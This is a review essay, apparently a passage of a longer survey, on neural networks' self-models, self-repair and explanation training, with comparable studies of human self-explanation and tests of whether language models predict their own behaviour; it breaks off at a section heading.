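In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) switched off an agent's self-model after training. The agents lived in a small grid world and learned by imitating a program that took the right actions. They were built to compare the functions that theories of consciousness propose, and Phua stresses that they are not conscious. Each agent stored what it needed to remember in a workspace of four slots of 16 numbers each. The self-model received a summary of the workspace, the rest of the agent's memory and the scores of its possible actions, and learned to predict whether the agent's report would be correct.

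In the first experiment, removing the self-model hardly changed the agent's accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the agent's confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. This result follows almost entirely from the wiring, because the part that produced the confidence score received input only from the self-model. With the self-model replaced by zeros, that part gave nearly the same score every time. The experiment shows that the self-model contained useful information about errors, but another source of the same information might have worked as well.

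The robustness test used a different task, in which the agent saw two cues, held them in its workspace during a delay, and then reported them. Phua added random noise to the workspace and increased it until report accuracy dropped to 75%. In the table, 0.04 means that the spread of the noise was 4% of the normal spread of the workspace's values.

| Agent | Noise at which accuracy fell to 75% |
| --- | --- |
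| Workspace only | about 0.04 |
| Workspace only, trained with dropout and weight decay | 0.033 |
| Workspace only, trained with noise in the workspace | 0.035 |
| Self-model agent | above 0.50 |
| Self-model agent with the self-model off | above 0.50 |

The self-model agent tolerated more than ten times as much noise as any of the others. But it did equally well when the self-model was turned off and its actions depended directly on the workspace, so its robustness didn't come from monitoring itself while it acted. The extra training may have made the agent robust by changing what it stored in its workspace, though Phua concludes only that robustness is a property of this type of agent and its training as a whole. Testing an agent trained on an equally demanding extra task unrelated to its own errors would help show whether the robustness came from learning about those errors or from extra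 training in general.

A rival explanation is that the self-model helps because it is a narrow bottleneck, which would filter out noise even if it predicted nothing about the agent. The self-model's 64 outputs varied mainly in two independent ways. If noise is spread equally over 64 directions, a module that passes on only two of them removes 31/32 of the noise's power.

Phua tested this in a pilot with five runs per agent, replacing the self-model with a learned bottleneck. That agent remained fragile, dropping to 75% accuracy at a noise level of 0.023. Of the five self-model agents, three stayed above 75% at every noise level tested and two dropped below it at about 0.17. However, the replacement could hold all 64 numbers in the workspace, so it didn't have to discard anything. The pilot therefore doesn't show what a narrower bottleneck would do. The earlier result with the self-model off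 is better evidence against this account, because the agent's actions then bypassed the bottleneck too.

Tolerating internal noise did not seem to protect agents from distribution shift. Phua measured how much accuracy each agent lost in unfamiliar conditions and compared this loss with three features, including how well the agent's confidence tracked its errors. Agents that scored higher on these features lost more accuracy, and the three features together correlated with the loss at 0.79. Only agents with a working self-model had informative confidence, so the result suggests that these agents were fragile, but Phua doesn't report their accuracy after the shift separately. Part of the correlation may also arise because agents without a workspace were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

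### Making an agent depend on its self-description

An agent can have an accurate self-model and ignore it, as Xie's agent did. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), developed a way to make an agent use its own description of its beliefs. They wanted its explanations to be faithful, so that changing the stated belief would change the behaviour to match.

A common way to obtain such a description is to train a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's memory into readable form. A decoder can show that some information is in memory, but not that the agent uses it. Feeding the decoder's output back to the agent doesn't solve this, because the agent already has that information in memory and gains nothing by learning to use the output.

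Roy and colleagues therefore reset the agent's memory during training while leaving the message intact. If f is the rule that updates the memory m, x is the next observation and z is the message, the update becomes

m' = f(x, z, m₀)

where m₀ is the memory from the start of the episode. The agent has now lost everything it learned in the episode except what the message contains, so it must learn both to write useful messages and to act on them. In one version, the agent simply tries to earn as much reward as it can after the reset. In another it learns to act as it would have acted without the reset, and in a third it learns to rebuild the lost memory.

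Roy and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained a duck with a nonsense name, such as "gavagai", and the agent had to find the requested duck. Between trials, the names were reshuffled among the rooms 10% of the time. The researchers inserted a message that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room, and recorded whether the agent went there. An agent that ignored the message would go to that room about a quarter of the time.

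When the message was a simple code giving the location of every duck, agents followed it far more often in all three versions than with an ordinary decoder. Feeding the decoder's message back without resets had only a tiny effect. The results were weaker when the message was a sentence about one duck. The version that learned from reward still worked best, while the version that rebuilt its memory either failed to become faithful or interfered with learning the task. Inserting correct messages also helped agents find ducks whose names had just been reshuffled, so a person could use the message to correct an agent's outdated belief.

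Roy and colleagues always reset the memory to the start of the episode, and inserting a message effectively requires the same reset. The experiment therefore shows only that a message can control an agent that has just lost its memory. An agent with its memory intact might still act on that memory when a message conflicts with it. Roy and colleagues also leave open whether messages would stay accurate in conditions unlike those of training, when a faithful self-description would be most useful for repair.

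### A network that tests its own parts

In the single-author preprint *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tried to learn which parts of a network matter by switching parts off, since a description of beliefs doesn't reveal this. The main experiments used an artificial network with 24 parts, whose roles the experimenter knew but hid from the learning program. Three parts were critical. Some pairs were backups for each other, so the network worked if either part was left on, while other pairs worked only together. A few parts had an idle duplicate that could replace them, and the rest did little or nothing.

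The program measured the effect of each test on inputs without labels:

C = average of (p₀ − p)² / variance of p₀

where p₀ is the intact network's output probability for an input and p is its output with the chosen parts off. For two parts i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

If losing either of two backups causes damage of 0.01 but losing both causes damage of 0.30, then J = 0.28. If two parts work only together, losing one causes the same damage as losing both, so when that damage is 0.30, J = −0.30.

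The program tested all 24 parts one at a time and then some of the 276 possible pairs, and learned to predict the effect of pairs it hadn't tried. Across 30 networks, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.88. In another 30 networks, Tomaszewski gave each tested pair the result of another. The error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the model had learned from the effects of particular pairs and not just the general range of effects.

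The program chose these pairs at random. A rule that favoured pairs with similar connections, similar activity or large individual effects did no better, and its average error was higher. This rule ranked the pairs before any pair-test results were available, whereas the four-legged robot of 2006 chose tests on which its current models disagreed.

This is a self-model only in a loose sense, because the predictor was a set of decision trees fitted to the test results, separate from the network it described. An outside engineer who ran the same tests could fit the same predictor, so the network has no privileged access to its own workings here. Tomaszewski likewise claims only predictive knowledge, not introspection.

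A much simpler method, adding the two parts' individual effects, often predicted better than the learned model. In an experiment with 20 networks, addition had an average error of 0.0039 on untried pairs, compared with 0.0268 for the learned model. Most pairs hardly interact, so addition is nearly exact for them. On a selection of pairs that do interact, the learned model did better, with an error of 0.0278 compared with 0.0538 for addition. A model trained only on tests of single parts had the lowest error on those pairs, at 0.0208.

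The learned model was good at finding backups. It got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 backup pairs, and its average precision was 0.54, where 1 means that all the backups come at the top of the list. Addition scored 0.011, which is the share of backups among all pairs (3 in 276), because it sets J to zero for every pair and so can't rank them. The learned model failed on pairs that work only together, getting the sign right for 18% of them.

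### Does the model improve decisions?

Tomaszewski next had the program choose which of six pairs to switch off while doing as little harm as possible. The score was regret, which is 0 for the best available pair and 1 for the worst:

regret = (C of the chosen pair − C of the best) / (C of the worst − C of the best).

A program that used the learned model to choose had an average regret of 0.2614, compared with 0.3826 for a program that had the same model but chose at random. The improvement therefore came from using the model's predictions. However, a program that only remembered the single tests and added their effects had a regret of 0.2859, which was not significantly different from 0.2614 (p = 0.24). This memory program used only 24 of the 80 tests that went into the model, and it picked the best pair in 33% of decisions, compared with 27% for the program that used the model.

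| Type of decision | Regret with memory and addition | Regret with the learned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Involving backups | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.211 |
| Involving parts that work only together | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.261 |

The averages are close because the experiment had equal numbers of each type. If a system faced only the first two types, the learned model would do better, based on these figures, only when more than about 39% of decisions involved backups. Backups make up about 1% of the pairs in the artificial network. A sensible design might use addition by default and the learned model where there are signs of an interaction, but the program would need a way to recognise those signs.

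Tomaszewski had earlier applied the same idea to repairing image classifiers. The program switched off units in a network with spare capacity, and then protected vulnerable ones by duplicating them. At each of seven points, it could briefly try four repairs. One version learned from these trials to predict the value of any repair, including untried ones, while the other chose the best repair it had tried. Both versions had the same number of trials. Afterwards, Tomaszewski damaged the networks in ways the program hadn't practised.

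On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the version with the learned model was 0.55 percentage points more accurate after damage, and it did better in 31 of 35 paired runs. About three quarters of the repairs it chose were ones it had never tried. On CIFAR-10, with a different network and 82 runs, the advantage was only 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.31 to +0.37). The model still predicted the value of repairs fairly well there, with a rank correlation of about 0.69, so accurate self-prediction wasn't enough to beat a direct search.

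On CIFAR-10, networks trained with dropout did better than both, beating the learned model by 4.4 points. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network learns to work with parts missing. For this kind of damage, training with many small faults protected the network more than a model that predicted which repairs would help.

### Repair without knowing what broke

Some networks compensate for missing parts without being trained to do so. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues studied a language model trained without dropout. When they removed a single attention layer, which lets the model combine information from different words, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up these layers, from models of several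 families and sizes. The models compensated on ordinary text, usually incompletely but sometimes too much, and the amount varied greatly between prompts.

One mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is the rescaling of a language model's final list of activations to a standard magnitude before the model scores the possible next words. Suppose the correct word has a score of 3, of which one head contributes 1. If removing the head reduces the list's magnitude by 10% before rescaling, the remaining 2 becomes 2/0.9, or about 2.22. The score falls by 0.78 instead of 1, so rescaling repairs 22% of the loss. They found that this effect could repair up to about 30%. The other mechanism involves neurons that normally lower the score of the word the model predicts, some of which lower it less when the head is missing.

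Neither mechanism requires the model to detect that a head is missing, because both respond to the activations that reach them, whatever caused the change. This compensation also makes a network harder to understand by experiment, because a part can seem unimportant when another takes over its work. Tomaszewski cites a 2026 analysis by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that ranking parts one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others. A program that tests its own parts would therefore need to test combinations of them.

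Engineers can also add a repair mechanism to a trained network. Zhuotong Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, treat each layer as a step in a process that a controller can correct. From clean examples, they learn where each layer's activations normally lie. When a new input pushes the activations away from that region, the controller looks for small corrections that bring them back. In simplified form, it chooses the corrections u to minimise

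sum over layers of (distance from the normal region)² + c·‖u‖²

where c sets the cost of making corrections. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the second is always 0 for clean images. A disturbed image changes the activations from (3, 0) to (3.6, 0.8). With c = 0.25, the best correction to the second activation is −0.64, which leaves an error of only 0.16.

The controller can work without information about what caused the disturbance, and the original network needs no retraining, though the corrections take extra computation for each input. The controller's record of normal activations is a very limited self-model, since it predicts something about the network but not what any part does. This also limits what the controller can repair. In the example, the first activation stays at 3.6 because 3.6 is a normal value. If a disturbance makes the activations for a cat exactly match those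 for a typical dog, the controller won't correct them.

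## Experiments on learning by explaining, in people and in machines

As an extra task, a learner can train on predicting its own activations or on explaining the material it is learning. Explaining may reduce brittleness even in a learner with no self-model, because a learner that knows why an answer is right may cope better with a problem that looks unfamiliar. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested this by making some learners explain and then measuring how well they perform.

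Explanations could improve learning for any of three reasons. They may contain information that the learner lacked, which is likely if someone else wrote them. Explaining also takes time or computation, which might have helped just as much if the learner had used it differently. Finally, explaining itself may change what the learner looks for. To show that explaining itself helps, an experiment must find that the improvement remains when information and effort are equal.

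### Students who explain a text to themselves

Research on learning by explaining began with a 1989 correlational study, in which the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues had eight college students talk through three worked examples from a physics textbook. The four students who did best on a later test averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. But explaining may not have caused the higher scores, since abler students might both explain more and score higher.

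In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted 14 eighth-graders to explain what they understood after each sentence of a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Ten others read the passage twice, which took roughly the same time. The prompted students improved more between a test before the reading and a test after it.

The passage gave the function of only 11 of the system's 22 parts and described the valves in veins without explaining why the pulmonary vein has none, which left students plenty to work out. Some test questions could be answered from a single sentence, some required students to combine several sentences, and others required them to apply what they had learned to health. Nobody gave the students explanations, and both groups spent about the same time, so the gain probably came from what the prompted students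 did with the text. Chi and colleagues allow that other constructive activities, such as drawing a diagram, may help too, so the gain may not be specific to explaining.

They also found that all the students who explained the most ended with a correct mental model of the circulatory system, while many of the others did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because students chose how much to explain, and ability could again account for the difference.

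Most later experiments also found that prompting helps. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports and found an average effect of g = 0.55, meaning the prompted group's mean score was 0.55 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a normal curve, the average prompted student did better than about 71% of unprompted students.

*Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023), a summary of these results for teachers, gives an average effect of 0.87 for prompts to conceptualise the material, 0.68 for prompts to explain it, and 0.42 for prompts to justify something. The effect was 0.79 when students studied a text and 0.48 when they solved problems. These figures come from different studies, with different students and subjects, so they don't show that switching from one prompt to another would change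 the effect by that much.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Bisra's team thinks self-explanation works partly by helping learners monitor their understanding and fill in what is missing. Metacognitive prompts, which are about the learner's own thinking, had the smallest average effect of any type, at 0.19, though on this account they might be expected to work especially well. Only three studies used them, so the result hardly refutes the idea, but the evidence that explaining helps students is much stronger than the evidence that it helps by making them monitor themselves.

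The results most relevant to brittleness come from transfer tests, which use problems unlike those the students practised. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found that prompting students to explain led to small to moderate improvements in their ability to transfer procedures on immediate tests. They found much less evidence that the benefits last or that prompting works reliably in classrooms. The immediate effects were larger when students had help producing good explanations. That help may have given them information as well as a reason to explain, which makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify.

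### Broad patterns and missed exceptions

Williams and Lombrozo proposed in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010) that people who explain something try to fit it into a unifying pattern. This would account for better transfer, because a broad pattern also covers cases the learner hasn't met. If the proposal is right, explaining should also harm learning when the pattern has exceptions.

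*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) confirmed this in two experiments. In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour and a feature that suited it to a hot or a cold climate, such as heavy insulation. Half the participants explained why each vehicle might belong to its category, and the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. For some participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For others, the experimenters swapped the climate features of two vehicles in every round, so the pattern had two exceptions and only the colours were fully reliable.

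When the pattern had no exceptions, the people who explained learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). When it had exceptions, they learned more slowly, and 52% of them never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Afterwards, the people who had explained knew more about which climate features went with which category and less about the colours.

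Both groups were talking, and for the same time, so extra effort can't account for a result that was better on one kind of feature and worse on another. Explaining must have directed attention toward the pattern. (A computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings, so the researchers couldn't check what people had actually said.)

In the second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. One group explained the behaviour during study, while the control group expected to explain it later. Age and personality each predicted the behaviour, either perfectly or with two exceptions. Explaining increased errors when there were exceptions (d = 0.54) but made no clear difference when the patterns were perfect. The extra errors were mainly about the individuals who didn't fit the patterns, and they persisted into the fifth and final round.

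Both experiments scored people on cases they had studied, where memorising works well, but memorising doesn't help with new cases. Suppose one person knows only the colours of the ten vehicles and another knows only a climate pattern that holds for 80% of vehicles, old and new. The first gets every old vehicle right and half the new ones by guessing, while the second gets 80% right on both. Knowing the pattern gives a higher score once more than 40% of the vehicles are new. Williams and colleagues report that Needham and Begg found this kind of trade-off in 1991. People who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better on analogous problems than people who memorised the solutions, but remembered the original examples less well.

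Explaining should therefore help when a shift preserves the pattern and hurt when it breaks the pattern. A learner that reached the rule "Daxes are for cold climates" by explaining may also take longer to notice that the rule has stopped working.

### Agents that learn to predict explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help machines that learn from rewards. They placed an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for picking the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the rest purple, while the shapes and textures came in matching pairs. The agent had to consider all four objects, because if it compared only three, several might look unique in some way.

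During training, a program wrote two kinds of explanation. One described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and the other stated, after each choice, which features made it right or wrong. The agent had an extra output for predicting these explanations, rather than receiving them as instructions, and training reduced its prediction errors along with the usual errors in its behaviour. Agents trained this way solved over 90% of the tasks in both a flat world and a three-dimensional one, and needed no explanations after training. Agents trained without explanations learned only some of the tasks in the flat world and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one.

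A further experiment tested agents under distribution shift. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't indicate which feature mattered. At test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose the object unique in that feature over 85% of the time, whichever feature it was, compared with the third expected by chance. Lampinen and colleagues trained three agents per condition, but the effect is large.

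This shows that explanations can determine how an agent generalises. It doesn't show that the agents became better at finding out which features matter, because the explanations supplied that information. If the program had consistently mentioned an irrelevant feature, the agents would presumably have relied on it just as much.

Several controls help to identify the cause of the gain:

| Training condition | Result |
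| --- | --- |
| Predict explanations of the agent's own situation and behaviour | largest benefit |
| Predict explanations that fit the room but not the agent's behaviour | much smaller benefit |
| Predict explanations taken at random from any room | no benefit |
| Receive explanations as input, without predicting them | no benefit |
| Reconstruct the images the agent receives, with no explanations | did not make up for their absence |

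Agents that predicted random explanations had the same extra output as agents that predicted relevant ones, so extra computation isn't enough to produce the improvement. Access to the information isn't enough either, since agents that received the explanations as input didn't use them. The agents improved when they had to predict relevant explanations. However, a program wrote these explanations using the correct answer, so predicting them is quite different from what Chi's students did, since they had to come up with the explanations themselves.

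Agents also learned to experiment, but only when trained with explanations. In each episode, only one kind of feature determined the reward, and the agent had three trials to discover which. It could use a "magic wand" to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and see whether picking a newly unique object earned a reward. A fourth trial, with ten times the reward, tested what it had discovered. This ability is useful after a perturbation, because the agent can test which features matter now instead of relying on those that mattered in training. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that explanations are necessary for learning it, and suggest that enough data might achieve the same for most of their tasks.

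*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes a version of the odd-one-out task for language models. Adding explanations to the prompt substantially improved average performance, as did chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Using both gave the most reliable generalisation. Chain of thought could help because of what the steps contain, or because writing more words gives the model more computation before it answers. Having the model write the same number of irrelevant words would help to separate these two effects.

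### Training on the words that people consider important

A person can also explain a classification by marking the words that justify it. Researchers call such a set of words a rationale. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, trained language models to give weight to the same words as people do, by minimising

L = L_task + λ·L_ER

where L_task is the usual error on the task, L_ER is the mismatch between the model's rationale and the human one, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Suppose a person marks only "wonderful" in "The acting is wonderful", which gives the rationale (0, 0, 0, 1). If the model's importance scores are (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6), the mean absolute mismatch is (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2. Training can reduce this by making the model rely less on "acting".

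Joshi and colleagues used BigBird-Base, a text classifier, and combined three ways of measuring which words it relied on with six ways of measuring the mismatch. They trained the model to tell positive from negative film reviews and tested it on reviews from other sources. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on a different dataset. Each result below is the average of three runs. The last column gives F1 scores, and the others give the percentage correct.

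| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Long film reviews (new) | Sentence pairs (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rationales | 94.2 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient scores, absolute mismatch | 94.1 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Gradient scores, ranking mismatch | 94.4 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Attention scores, absolute mismatch | 93.9 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Learned scores, cross-entropy mismatch | 94.1 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

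Rationales made no significant difference on familiar data but a large difference on unfamiliar data, sometimes for the worse. The ranking method had the best score of all on the new sentence pairs but did worse on long reviews than using no rationales. Methods that used learned scores often did badly. Joshi and colleagues think this may be because they hadn't trained those scores to be faithful. Absolute mismatch worked best for reviews, and the researchers suggest that it guides the model firmly without requiring every marked word to count equally.

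The results on familiar reviews hardly differ, so a developer who has only familiar data can't easily tell which methods will help after a shift and which will do harm. With 18 combinations and three runs of each, some of the best results may also be partly luck. The model without rationales was erratic on long reviews, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so some of the benefit may come from preventing occasional bad runs.

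These gains come at least partly from information about which kinds of word to rely on. Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks on individual reviews with a general list of words that express sentiment, and this often worked about as well on the new reviews. The list gave the model this information without explaining why any particular review was positive. It helped less on artificial tests of specific language skills, where only one of the models trained with it failed less often on average than the model without rationales.

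Joshi and colleagues also report that marking rationales improved performance on unfamiliar data more than spending the same amount of annotators' time labelling additional examples. For a team with a fixed number of annotation hours, this is better evidence than a comparison that ignores the time spent marking rationales.

The results may not hold for current language models. BigBird-Base is small by today's standards, and for a large model trained on restaurant, product and film reviews from across the web, these tests may not involve a distribution shift at all. A useful replication would need text, or types of error, that the larger model's training didn't cover.

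### Models that select their evidence before answering

Rationales influenced how Joshi and colleagues' models learned, but those models still read the whole text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested models in which one network selects part of the text as the rationale and a second network answers using only that part. If someone adds a misleading sentence, the first network can leave it out, so the second never receives it.

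Chen and colleagues inserted sentences that overlapped with the text or the question but didn't change the right answer. For example, adding "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review doesn't make the review negative. They used five tasks to compare models that select evidence with one that reads everything. The table gives scores before and after the insertions for one of the two selection methods they tried.

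| Task | Reads everything | Selects evidence | Selects evidence, trained on correct selections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Yes/no questions | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Finding answers in a text | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

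Chen and colleagues conclude that selecting evidence generally made models more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less under attack. But when finding answers in a text, the model that read everything still scored higher after the attack, and on the yes/no questions the difference was only 0.6 points. The clear gains were in checking claims and in beer reviews. The selecting models also contain two networks instead of one, so the comparison is not equal-budget, though an extra network would not explain why they did so much worse on hotel reviews.

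That failure happened because the selecting network had learned which words usually matter without learning to check what they described. The task was to judge a hotel's cleanliness, and the inserted sentences described something else, such as a car, as clean or dirty. The network picked out "clean" or "dirty" 98.5% of the time, but "old" or "new" only half the time. Its selection was therefore open to the same kind of mistake as the answer it was supposed to protect, and once it had chosen "dirty", the second network had little else to base its answer on.

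For two of the tasks, people had marked the correct selections. Training the selector on these raised scores on ordinary text but left scores under attack about the same, so the attack caused a larger drop. In the claim-checking task, when the false sentence came at the start, the selector trained this way included both the real evidence and the false sentence in 77% of cases, compared with 34% for the selector without this training. Examples of good evidence teach a network what evidence looks like, and these false sentences imitate it.

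Training on examples of what to leave out worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random sentences from Wikipedia into each training text and trained the selector to reject them. In checking claims, the score under attack rose from 82.6 to 87.0, almost as high as without an attack. A model that learned to identify evidence but still read the whole text gained only 1.6 points from the same treatment, rising from 77.1 to 78.7. The added sentences served as examples of distractions, and they apparently helped more when the model could discard text.

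### Explanations with no human teacher

Human rationales always bring in human knowledge, which makes it hard to tell what explaining contributes by itself. Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, removed that source by having one network judge another's explanations. A "learner" first trains to classify images in the usual way. It then produces an explanation for each image, for example a map of the pixels that most influenced its answer. A "critic" tries to classify the image from the map alone. If the critic fails, the map didn't contain enough relevant information, and the critic's error becomes part of the learner's training:

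L = L_class + λ·L_critic

The learner still has to classify the original images well, which discourages it from producing good maps unrelated to its answers. After training, the learner works without the critic.

Stammer and colleagues tested the method on images with a confound, a feature that gives away the answer in training but not at test. In one set, each handwritten digit had a grey patch in the corner whose shade depended on the digit. A second set contained computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the learner's explanations for these were logical rules instead of maps. In a third, the digits themselves were coloured, so that all nines in training might be purple. The critic's images also contained the confound in one version of each test but not in the other, where the ordinary learner was also trained on those clean images.

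| Images | Confounded critic: ordinary → self-explaining | Clean critic: ordinary → self-explaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with a grey patch | 63.5 → 79.0 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
| Scenes of objects | 86.0 → 90.9 | 91.2 → 95.6 |
| Coloured digits | 59.3 → 57.6 | 87.2 → 46.0 |

The gain of 15.5 points on digits with a patch is striking because neither network had any clean images. One plausible reason is that a map highlighting a corner reveals much less about a digit than a map tracing its outline, so training with the critic favoured learners that relied on the outline. With coloured digits, the map highlights the same pixels whether the learner uses their colour or their shape, so the critic can't distinguish a good reason from a bad one. In that case, the clean images helped far more as ordinary training data than as material for the critic.

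To check whether any extra feedback would have helped, Stammer and colleagues replaced the critic with one that guessed at random. On 150 photos of birds, accuracy was 87.1% with ordinary training, 93.1% with the real critic and 87.2% with the random one, so the benefit depended on the critic's judgements. They ran this control only on ordinary images, not on the confounded images where the method also produced gains. With 30 bird photos, the method scored slightly worse than ordinary training (63.8% against 66.0%), perhaps because early explanations are poor and the critic then reinforces them.

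The explanations also became more faithful by standard tests. Removing the pixels that a map marked as important reduced the learner's performance more than before, and removing other pixels reduced it less. For a model that answered questions about pictures and explained its answers in words, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.7%, but this was a single run.

### Explanations that change when the answer does not

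Some networks have explanations built into the way they compute their answers. A self-explaining network turns an input into a few interpretable concepts, then combines them into a score using a coefficient for each. The concepts and coefficients are the explanation. The designers hoped that similar inputs would produce similar explanations.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports that small changes to the input can defeat this. Suppose a network scores an image as 2·(stripes) + 2·(four legs), and an image has the value 1 for stripes and 0 for four legs. If a small alteration swaps these values, the score is still 2, but the explanation changes from stripes to legs. The paper describes altered inputs that changed the explanations of existing networks in a similar way. The designers had kept the coefficients stable but had not made the first step,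 from input to concepts, robust.

In the example, both explanations are faithful because each identifies what produced the score. Whether language models explain their own behaviour faithfully is a separate question. The altered image shows that the network's concepts are unreliable, which checking only its answers would not reveal.

Models that select their evidence have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes an attack that adds trigger words to a text so that the model selects different evidence but gives the same answer. Training on human rationales did not prevent this, and training the models to keep their answers stable under attack did not make their explanations significantly more stable.

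A system's explanations can therefore be brittle even when its answers are robust. If the system uses those explanations to decide what to repair, a disturbance that doesn't affect its performance could still lead it to change a part that was working.

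## Tests of what language models know about themselves

A language model can describe its own behaviour fluently whether or not the description is true, so researchers test its self-model by having it predict something they can check. In the most common test, the model predicts whether a change to a prompt would change its answer. The researchers then run both versions of the prompt in fresh conversations and compare the results with the prediction. A good score shows that the model can predict its own behaviour, but not that it uses those predictions to avoid mistakes, which the claim about brittleness requires.

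### Predicting the answer to an altered prompt

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of nine such tasks, built from questions about mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the right answer, 623, to a simple arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Asked in a separate query whether the addition would change their answer, both models predicted that it wouldn't.

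Raw accuracy is a poor measure here because a model whose answers change after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall rate at which the model's answers change. A raw score of 97% for this model would give a skill of only 0.02, while a score of 70% for a model whose answers change half the time would give 0.20.

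The 18 models showed measurable but limited skill, which didn't simply follow general ability. Some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger ones at judging whether an edit would change the answer.

Some errors suggest that models predict what is typical instead of what they themselves do. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the probability that its solution to a programming problem would use any of several listed built-in functions. It answered 0.92, reasoning that most programmers would use one of them, max(). Only one of its five solutions used any of the listed functions. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if that rate were 0.92, one or none of the five solutions would use a listed function in only about 1 in 5,000 such tests.

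### How large a change would it take?

A model could also explain an answer by finding a similar case in which it would have answered differently. For example, if it predicts heart disease for a patient, it might explain that it would have predicted no heart disease if the patient's blood pressure were lower. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations from seven models, using simplified data on income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask each model about every possible case, about 1,600 to 1,920 per dataset, and find the smallest change that altered its answer.

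When asked only for a case with the opposite answer, the models nearly always succeeded, but they made larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the most extreme house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer reveals almost nothing about where o3's boundary between the two answers lies.

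The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would work, and the models now tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of suggestions that changed the answer fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across all the models and datasets, only 15% of suggestions were the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

If a model's answers near its decision boundary were random, even a perfect self-model would often fail this test. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked this by rewording the income question 50 times for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Of the suggestions that originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so unstable answers explain few of the errors.

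An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), used similar checks. To test one type of explanation, redaction, the researchers had the model blank out the words it identified as important and checked whether its answer changed. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task is little reason to trust a model's explanations on another.

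### Do explanations help an observer?

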